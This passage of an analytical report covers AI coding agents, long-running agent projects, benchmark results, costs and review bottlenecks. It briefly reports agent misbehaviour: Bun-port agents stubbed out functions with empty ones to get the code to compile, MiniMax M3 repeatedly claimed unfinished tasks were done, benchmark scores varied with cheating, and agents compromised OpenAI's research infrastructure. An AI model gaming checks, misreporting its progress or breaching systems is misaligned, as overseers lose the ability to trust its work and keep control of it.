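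*AIGQ* (2026) directly tested whether daily updates improve a system that suggests search queries on the homepage of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, people clicked on the suggestions more often when reinforcement learning updated the model every day. This is good evidence for continued training where tastes change quickly and clicks provide immediate feedback.

Evidence about coding agents is weaker. Mammoth Times' *Alibaba launches a large model trained inside a coding platform* (February 2026), a press release, reports that as Alibaba updated its Qoder model while people were using it, users kept 3.85% more of its code and tool failures fell by 61.5%. The first figure measures much the same thing as Cursor's 2.28%, but the release describes changes over time, so anything else Alibaba changed in that period could explain part of the gains. In August 2026, Cursor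 still said it shipped improved versions of Composer several times a day. *InitGen* (September 2026) also reports gains from training on recent use, but it counts clicks on suggestions, which can't be compared with edits that stay in a codebase.

Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, but they want the model itself to decide when and how to update, so that human knowledge doesn't limit it. They argue that a fixed model becomes unsafe as its surroundings change, in reply to the objection that it is safer because developers can test it thoroughly. That is a good reason to update models but a weaker reason to do so without human review, since people had to correct the rewards at both Cursor and Meta. Their argument also applies only to work with a reward that developers can trust, which excludes the businesses and lawsuits that Patel worries about.

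Even with a good reward, retraining needs lessons that apply to many users, as they do for Cursor Tab. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but one company produces little data. Cursor uses at least two billion tokens in a single five-hour cycle. If each repair takes a million tokens, as Ord guesses for tasks of about an hour and a half, a billing agent that makes 40 repairs a night would need 50 nights to produce two billion, whereas an employee may need to see the problem only once.

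Patel suggests solving this by training the model, without its notes or history, to match the predictions it makes at the end of a long session, when the whole session is in its context window. This would transfer what the model learned in the session to its weights and, like Cursor's hints, would teach it far more than a single score does. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work alongside someone for a week, and that a thumbs-up would then start the transfer. The method needs no automatic verifier, but the agent must have drawn the right conclusions during the week, and the user must be able to tell whether it did.

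## Long unbroken runs and the human work around them

An agent that works beside someone for a week, as Patel imagines, doesn't have to stay in one session. How long an agent runs is also different from its time horizon, which METR measures by how long a task takes a skilled person. In a pilot for *Buildrix* (2026), a set of building engineering tasks, the average agent run lasted nine minutes and cost $0.58, while engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours per task. The agents averaged 78 points and the engineers 84. The comparison is rough because it covers only eight tasks, but a short run can evidently cover a lot of human work. A long run can also consist of very small tasks. The billing agent, for example, could spend eight hours overnight on repairs that would each take a programmer ten minutes.

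Elapsed time doesn't measure effort well either. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which gives agents three hours per task, the slowest model took 141 seconds per step and the fastest took 23. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) counts tokens instead of hours, partly because several agents working in parallel can use more computing in an hour than one agent.

### Bun, rewritten in eleven days

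Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at the public price. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

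Sumner set up about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. Each handled a small piece, such as one file or one failing test, so the 11-day run consisted of many short jobs. Gergely Orosz mentions in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents once fixed compiler errors from midnight to 11:30 a.m. while the team slept.

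Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and he tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the first full run, agents began undoing each other's work, and he had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

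The project also started with an unusually good verifier in Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks in a full run. The tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they worked unchanged on the new version. When Sumner first ran them on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, the number was down to 23. He merged the new code only after every test passed on every platform.

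Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and did necessary work. Zig always ran that line, but Rust left it out of the version released to users, so a feature broke there but still worked in the developers' version.

The new Bun is widely used. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, searched the installed copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. This confirms Anthropic ships the translated version, though we can't tell from this how many faults remain.

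### A C compiler built by sixteen agents

Translating Bun required little new design. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. A C compiler turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile the core of the Linux operating system.

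Carlini's software started a new session whenever an agent finished one, and the project took nearly 2,000 sessions. If all 16 agents ran the whole time, they worked a total of 5,376 hours and averaged about 2.7 hours per session. Each session began with an empty context window and relied on the code, the tests and notes from earlier sessions, much as the billing agent does.

He put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. For example, he limited the test output because long printouts filled the context window, and he had agents run a 1% or 10% sample of the tests because they would otherwise spend hours running them all. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks on every change.

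When the agents started trying to compile Linux with their new compiler, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than one agent. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files and leaving a random selection to the new compiler. A failure then pointed to a bug in how the new compiler handled those files, and each agent could work on a different bug.

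The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites but still had serious faults. It produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimisation turned off. It also relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on common PC processors, because its own code for that stage exceeds the 32-kilobyte limit, at over 60 kilobytes. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison. Lattner expects AI to automate much of the work of rewriting and translating software, which would make design more important.

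### Why published successes mislead

Both authors work for the company that sells the model, and both projects were impressive enough to write about. Anthropic reports that its developers moved ten code packages to new languages in about a month. To calculate a success rate, we'd also need to know how many migrations they abandoned, and companies have little reason to publish that number.

Carlini gave the same project to successive models and reports how the earlier ones failed. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The success with Opus 4.6 therefore came from a new model, not from practice at writing compilers.

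Counting unreported failures would also raise the average cost of a success. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Orosz compares the $165,000 token bill to one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company, so three engineers would cost about $495,000 in salary. If only one in three such projects succeeded, each success would also cost about $495,000 in tokens, plus the pay of anyone supervising. That price would still be reasonable for a company that wants the result in two weeks.

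Orosz thinks others can repeat the feat if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. The billing company might have such an engineer, but its tests didn't cover leap years.

### What extra hours buy

METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on research engineering in 2024. The agents did better when both had little time, but the experts overtook them when both had a lot. The 2026 tests that vary the time limit compare agents only with each other, so they can show whether agents now use long runs better, but not whether agents have caught up with people.

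Agents gain from extra hours on some tasks. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), agents design electronic circuits, and extending the time limit from two hours to six raised the pass rates of all five configurations shown by 14 to 20 percentage points. The gain depends on how much the model reasons before acting. In a comparison of five reasoning settings on one model, pass rates rose by 6 and 10 points after the second hour at the two highest settings and did not rise at the other three. In every failed run at the lowest setting, the agent made its last change to the circuit within the first hour.

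*OWE-Bench* (2026) reports a gain at even longer time limits. On an aircraft design task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10.8 points higher with 16 hours than with eight, although the uncertainty ranges from 2.1 to 19.3 points. GLM-5.3 worked the same number of hours and scored the same regardless of the limit it was told. Some agents kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one. An agent can avoid this by saving its best version, if it can tell which one is best.

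In other tests, the extra time helped agents little. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 34 of them in the first of the three hours. In *ResearchGym* (2026), progress on AI research tasks typically stopped after about nine hours, and agents spent much of the remaining time on retries and near-identical experiments.

Training can postpone this levelling off. *AREX-2* (2026) describes an agent trained for long tasks, which averaged 54.4 points on programming problems after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. The two comparison models stopped improving earlier, one at 44.7 points after two hours and the other at 39.1 after three. But the trained agent's progress also slowed, from a gain of 11.5 points in the second hour to only 4.8 over the next three.

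Agents also misjudge when to stop. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects in which the agents used less than half their model-usage budget. One declared its project complete seven hours early. In one run, the agent tested and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then never revised its approach again, although it had 110 hours left. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, MiniMax M3 claimed to have finished an average of 58 times per unsolved run. The harness checked each claim and sent the agent back to work. Without such a check, an overnight run may end soon after people leave.

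It is also unclear whether a large budget is better spent on one long session or several short ones. *Stateless Language Agents* cites a study of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens, in which agents at first improved faster than repeated fresh attempts would have but fell behind them as the sessions grew. In *OWE-Bench*, splitting the time into shorter attempts and keeping the best one did worse than a single long run. Both results could be right if long sessions help until the accumulated history starts to hinder the agent. Sumner and Carlini avoided the choice by starting new sessions often and carrying the code forward, so agents could build on earlier work without reading everything written in previous sessions.

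*Into the Unknown* (2026) compared nine agents on open scientific problems from 15 papers and found that longer runs weren't better. GPT-5.6 Sol had the shortest median run, at 2.9 hours, and the best results, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest, at 19.5 hours, and some of the worst results. Each agent chose how long to work, so this mostly reflects differences between models and doesn't show how Sol would do if it worked for 19 hours.

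All these experiments measure persistence on one piece of work, not improvement from one task to the next. Extra time can even reduce the advantage of experienced agents by giving fresh agents longer to catch up, as Qin and colleagues found.

### Code that gets harder to change

A long run may also leave later sessions with worse material to work on. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents write a program and then extend it several times, across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent wrote a tool that searches Python files, then added support for other programming languages and more complex searches. At each stage, the agent received its own earlier code but none of the earlier conversation, and it never saw the tests.

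None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the stages. This strict score overstates how often new work failed, because each stage also repeats the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can fail every later stage. Counting only the tests for the new stage, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%.

The researchers also measured how the code was organised. Programmers usually prefer several simple functions to one that tries to do everything, because a change to a complicated function is more likely to break something. Orlanski and colleagues gave each function f a weight:

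mass(f) = CC(f) × √L(f)

CC(f) is the number of independent paths through function f, and L(f) is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a CC above 10. Erosion rose between the first and last stages in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function in Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240. The share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in about three-quarters of runs.

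Human projects deteriorate too, but less often. Erosion rose over time in 53% of 473 open-source projects. Their average erosion was 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' code. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step adds a whole set of features, whereas the human figures come from commits (saved changes to the code) chosen at random from each project's history. Many of the human projects were also large and established, while the agents' programs were new.

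The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last, whereas on an experience curve the cost of repeated work falls. But each stage added new requirements to a growing program, which would raise costs for a person too, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from bad code.

Agents told to avoid messy code wrote cleaner code from the start, but it usually still deteriorated. The instruction reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but with it the model passed only 9.2% of stages. GPT-5.4 was an exception, and its code improved from start to finish with the same instruction. These models are no longer among the latest. Nobody asked the agents to tidy up between stages, whereas Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicated code.

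If the billing agent makes hundreds of repairs by adding special cases to the same date function, each repair may pass its test but make the next one harder. The code would then get worse even as the agent's notes about it improved.

### The price of running all year

An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces 1.58 billion tokens in a year, which cost about $31,500 at $20 per million. But writing may be a small part of the bill, because the agent also has to read. In Sumner's project, the agents reread 72 billion tokens that the provider had stored from earlier requests, over 100 times as many as they wrote. He gives the total cost but not the price of each kind of token. The prices in the table reproduce his total almost exactly.

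| Kind of token | Number | Implied price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 690 million | $50 | $34,500 |
| New input | 5.9 billion | $10 | $59,000 |
| Stored input, read again | 72 billion | $1 | $72,000 |
| Total | | | $165,500 |

Output accounts for only about a fifth of the cost. At these prices and proportions, an agent writing 50 tokens a second would cost about $378,000 a year, including about $79,000 for output.

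Real agents write more slowly on average, since they also wait for tests to run. Sumner's bill comes to $234 per agent per day when spread over 64 agents and 11 days, or about $85,000 a year. The true figure was higher, because he didn't have 64 agents running all the time. Carlini's project, which used an older model, cost about $89 per agent per day, or $33,000 a year. These daily costs work out to roughly $4 to $10 an hour, compared with about $80 for an engineer on a salary of $165,000. But an hour of an agent's time isn't worth the same as an hour of an engineer's, and many of Sumner's agents were only checking other agents' work.

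Spending inside AI companies is already at this level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. Over a year of 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or almost 25 hours, for each workday of human labour. This is equivalent to about one agent running day and night for every researcher at work.

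### How people limit the gain

Suppose that people have to do a share h of a job and agents do the rest s times faster than before. If nothing else changes, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people do 20% of the work and the rest runs ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. The first column of speed-ups in the table uses the factor of 4.4 that an agent gains by working every hour of the year.

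| Share people must do | Rest 4.4 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 2.6 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 3.7 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 4.2 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Sumner's port took 11 days instead of the year he had estimated, which is about 33 times faster. By this formula, people can have done at most about 3% of the year's work at their old speed. Their share could be that small because Bun's developers had already written the tests. A company that had to write a million such checks first would see a far smaller gain.

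In OpenAI's records from the six months before its report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. Stepping in could be as small as answering a question, but if the question comes at 8 p.m. and nobody answers until 9 a.m., the agent loses 13 hours. If half of such tasks need no help and one task doesn't affect the next, an agent that has to do four in order has about a 6% chance of finishing without a person. It will get more done overnight if it can leave a stuck task and start another that doesn't depend on it.

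At the billing company, the agent makes 40 repairs a night. If the programmer takes 15 minutes to review each one, she needs ten hours a day to keep up. She can let the repairs pile up, hire someone else to review them, or review them less carefully.

### Where the extra code goes

The third option was common at the software company that *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests (sets of proposed changes accepted into the company's code). By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 a month to 44.

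The company had three times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had twice the load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because volume also grew, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

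So far the company has found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and new AI-written code didn't lead to an unusually high number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. Both measures could miss a fault like the leap-year bug. Less careful review also gives an agent less feedback to learn from.

Developers at this company may also have become better at giving agents work. Their output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and was twice its previous level after nine months of use. But the models improved over the same period, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised each developer's output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain gains.

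Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from less than $2 to about $19 per pull request. Some of that increase came from developers who switched from Cursor, and the figures don't include what Cursor cost.

Other projects show a similar strain on review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. People reviewed less than 30% of the pull requests from those it classes as operators of agent fleets, but that share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Reviewing AI-written code can also take people longer. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that AI-generated code went through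 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. After adopting all three kinds of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not.

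The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software needs both code and later human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. If the inputs have equal weight, output is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If X rises tenfold and H stays the same, Y rises by 26%. An unlimited amount of code would hardly raise it further. Their full model repeats this at several stages of production, with weights fitted to the data.

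The figures come mostly from public projects and cover some tools much weaker than today's agents. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the researchers had to use matching to make a fair comparison. Low use of new apps could mean that the apps are bad or that people haven't found them yet. The estimate of σ could change if agents take over more of the reviewing and releasing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, software already reviews more pull requests than people do.

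### Always-on agents and interruptions

An always-on assistant runs in the background and starts work when a message arrives, a timer goes off or something breaks. Bun's team has a system like this. A testing program sends artificial inputs to parts of Bun around the clock and passes any bugs it finds to Claude, which writes a repair for a person to review. In roughly the first two months, the program ran those parts 100 billion times and Claude proposed around 15 repairs, or about two a week, which is little practice for a system that runs continuously.

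Agents also stop for reasons unrelated to their work. According to Orosz, American export controls made Fable temporarily unavailable in 2026. After finding in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Two weeks is about 4% of a year, less than many employees take as holiday. But employees don't all take their holiday at once, whereas losing a model stops every copy. A company can switch to another model, although notes written by the first may be less useful to the second, as Li and colleagues found with lessons from different models.

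OpenAI's own researchers switched in this way in August, when new security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra. The following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing went to other models, so the restrictions interrupted one model's practice but left the company's chips almost as busy as before.

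## Capability trends, and what forecasters infer from them

Most of the improvement in companies' agents has come from switching to newer models. The best-known record of that progress is METR's 50% time horizon, the time skilled humans need for tasks that an agent is predicted to complete half the time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
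| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (date of test) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR first gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It has few tasks long enough to test the strongest models and considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. Its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counts cheating.

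A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. In November 2026 Epoch switched the index to a Bayesian method, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted, so older and newer scores may not be exactly comparable.

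New benchmarks keep appearing because the old ones become too easy for models. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which tests agents on economically valuable work. The best model scored only 12%.

Both trends compare successive models. METR starts its agents afresh on each task, so an agent can't raise its score by learning from earlier tasks.

### How much the three causes explain

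Time horizons measure tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. An agent that finishes a ten-hour task in 20 minutes scores the same as one that works on it all night, so longer working hours can't directly explain the rise in time horizons.

Practice on the job can't explain much either, since most developers keep a model's weights fixed after release. Practice in the developer's training environments is a more likely explanation. Both trends sped up in 2024, the year OpenAI introduced o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. But Epoch dates the change in its index to April, and OpenAI didn't release a preview of o1 until September. Such turning points are hard to date exactly, so the timing is weak evidence at best.

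Comparing progress across subjects is more informative. If practice with exact scores drives progress, models should have improved most where a computer can check the answer. In a late November update on thezvi, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same update, Mowshowitz calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

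A shortage of data can't easily explain that contrast, because pre-training includes an enormous amount of good prose. The writer Kelsey Piper found that models wrote detective fiction better when she asked them to predict how an existing book continued than when she asked them to write. That suggests they acquire some of the skill in pre-training, and that later training fails to bring it out. But judgements of prose differ, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks considers Google's Gemini Neon great at writing. Developers may also have put more effort into maths and code, which sell well.

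The most direct evidence on self-correction comes from an older METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced time horizons. In it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of failed runs by what had gone wrong.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up or submitted too early | 8 | 16 |
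| Reasoned or calculated wrongly | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated failed actions accounted for 39% of GPT-4's failures but 6% of o1's, a larger difference than chance would plausibly produce in samples of this size. An agent that stops repeating a failed action has at least noticed that it failed. But the table covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often either model repaired a mistake, and o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did. Half of o1's failures came from stopping too early, sometimes when further checking might have revealed a fault. The sample also predates every agent now in use.

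The repair formula from the experiments on self-correction shows how much recovery would have to improve to account for the whole trend. At a constant risk of failure, the time horizon is inversely proportional to the rate of unrepaired errors. The horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. If GPT-4 repaired none of its errors and Opus 4.6 makes errors at the same rate, Opus 4.6 must repair 99.5% of them. If it repairs 90%, recovery accounts for a tenfold increase, and its error rate must also be a twentieth of GPT-4's. So self-correction could have contributed a great deal even if other improvements contributed more.

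### Compute, data, spending and researchers

Larger models with more training data make fewer errors even if nobody teaches them to recover. Developers have also hired more researchers, who find better training methods and build better harnesses. Spending on all of this has risen steeply. In the November filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, more than twice the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the rest runs to 2045.

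These commitments pay for future models, so they can't explain past progress, but they show how quickly the main rival cause is growing. Use is growing too. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. When causes grow together, their effects are hard to separate, which is also a problem with experience curves.

Developers could separate the causes by experiment. They could give copies of one pre-trained model different amounts of reinforcement learning and measure each copy's time horizon. The differences would show the effect of practice, since the copies would share the same size and pre-training data. To measure self-correction, researchers could compare an agent's normal runs with runs in which it can't revise its work after a failed test. METR could do this with its existing tasks.

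According to Mowshowitz's late November update, OpenAI showed that month how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had changed over time, and proposed using it to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. If perplexity improved at a steady pace while time horizons lengthened faster and faster, the acceleration would probably come from something after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning or better harnesses. If both accelerated, better pre-training would be the simpler explanation.

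The effect of the harness is easier to isolate, because Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights in different harnesses. A chart of each model's best score therefore reflects improvements in the software around the model as well as in the model itself. Part of that software preserves what the agent has learned during a task, so some of the apparent progress between models may be better learning within a task.

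### AI research as a feedback loop

When the billing agent repairs a date function, the company gets better billing software, but the agent's weights stay the same. An agent that works on AI research can improve the next model's training method, environments or harness, and that model might then do better research. Neither agent has to remember anything for this to happen, because the improvement is built into the next model or its harness. People have nothing comparable, since a good teacher can train better programmers but can't redesign their brains.

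The strength of this feedback depends on two numbers. Suppose that each new model makes research s times faster, and that the next improvement of the same size takes d times as much research as the last one. If T_k is the time the developer needs for improvement k, then

T_(k+1) = T_k × d / s

If s is 1.3 and the first improvement takes 12 months, the next two take 11.1 and 10.2 months when d is 1.2. When d is 1.4, they take 12.9 and 13.9 months, although agents still speed up research by 30% each time. Faster research accelerates progress only if s exceeds d. A developer could therefore truthfully report that agents have made its staff far more productive while its models improve no faster than before.

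Evidence for a high s comes mostly from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. It also says that AI can't yet design and build its own successor, and that this outcome isn't inevitable. More code doesn't mean proportionately more research. Under the formula that Demirer and colleagues fitted to software projects, eight times as much code with no change in other human effort would raise output by only about 26%. Their estimate comes from ordinary developers, so it may be too low for an AI company, where the code often runs experiments.

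In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Even if they are right, and that 26% used to take 26% of the researchers' time, doing it instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. Agents also help with the work that people lead, which adds an unknown amount to the total speedup.

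### Anthropic's warning to investors

In an amended filing in early November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz, who quotes the sentence on thezvi, finds it highly alarming that a company would say this in such a document. The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities. In the 2025 version, dramatic acceleration meant making two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

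The claim is narrower in context. *Anthropic警示* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, translates the whole paragraph. Anthropic bases its expectation on internal measurements and on what it thinks upcoming models will be able to do. It had not concluded that any existing model had crossed the threshold, although it was still evaluating the data. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the claim the same way.

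Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had in the past noticed large increases in its pace of development only after they happened. That makes its judgement about current models less reassuring, because its measurements might have missed an acceleration that is already under way. The admission also makes the company's other internal figures less reliable.

Such filings give reasons for caution in both directions. Companies list risks in them partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so they mention possibilities they may consider unlikely. IT之家 also notes that a prospectus is promotional, and that a company may want investors to think its product will soon improve itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's original October filing as making this self-improvement loop the core of its business plan. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals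 without the loop.

Anthropic does not expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its leading models without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering a policy change that would keep people in control. If people have to understand and approve each step, their share of the work limits how fast the loop can run, as with overnight repairs at the billing company. AI systems could take over some of the checking. In his early November update, Mowshowitz cites a result in which AI reviewers found more than 50% of the major errors in research papers and human reviewers found 27%. He warns that this doesn't show the AI reviewers' findings are more useful.

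### Whether research runs out of computing power

Agents can write experiments much faster than chips can run them. If experiments already use all the available computing power, adding more agents only makes the queue longer, and the agents also use chips that could have run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which here measures how easily research labour can replace computing. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and the same kind of production formula as Demirer and colleagues, with research labour and research computing as the two inputs. A σ near zero means that a company needs both inputs in fixed proportions.

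Their baseline estimate of σ is about 2.6. If the two inputs have equal weight, ten times as much labour with the same computing then multiplies research output by about 4.6. Their second version accounts for experiments needing more computing as the leading models grow. It measures computing by how many experiments a company can run near the scale of those models. The estimate of σ is then about zero, which means that ten times as much labour adds nothing.

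The two versions make different assumptions about whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. If they do, a company can test many ideas cheaply, and the baseline is closer to the truth. The second version is closer if some methods show their worth only in large models. Khatri and colleagues predicted the results of a long training run from its first half, which supports the use of small experiments, although some methods that led early on later fell behind.

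The data can't settle the question, because they cover only four companies, where labour and computing grew together. They also cover only human labour. An agent needs no wages while it waits for results, and it can put more effort into designing each experiment so that it needs fewer. On the other hand, an agent uses computing just to think, and OpenAI's researchers already spend a lot on tokens.

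### What the forecasters disagree about

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do his small company's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing up receipts and missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI would learn the details and preferences of a job as well as a person does. Until then, he thought, the lack of on-the-job learning would hold back the automation of most office work, even if models improved in other ways. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that this was a major obstacle, according to Transformer.

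Patel also argued that simple ideas take a long time to get working. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 looks straightforward in retrospect, but two years passed between the releases of GPT-4 and o1. He expected computer use to be harder, partly because a model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replies that most of those two years went into finding the idea and committing to it. He estimates that once OpenAI knew it worked, turning it into a finished model took about four months. Developers now have far more money and can use reasoning models to help with the research, so he would bet that both of Patel's milestones arrive earlier.

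Mowshowitz also thinks users have not tried very hard to fit agents to particular jobs. Employers spend months or years training a new employee, and hardly anyone has put as much effort into an agent. A company could give the agent a library of good examples, write down the reasons for past decisions inside the code, and train the model a little on its own work. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is one way to do this training. It adds a small set of trainable weights to a fixed model, which Transformer compares to putting a sticky note with your own changes in a cookbook. A LoRA is cheap enough to make for each customer, but it can't teach a very different skill.

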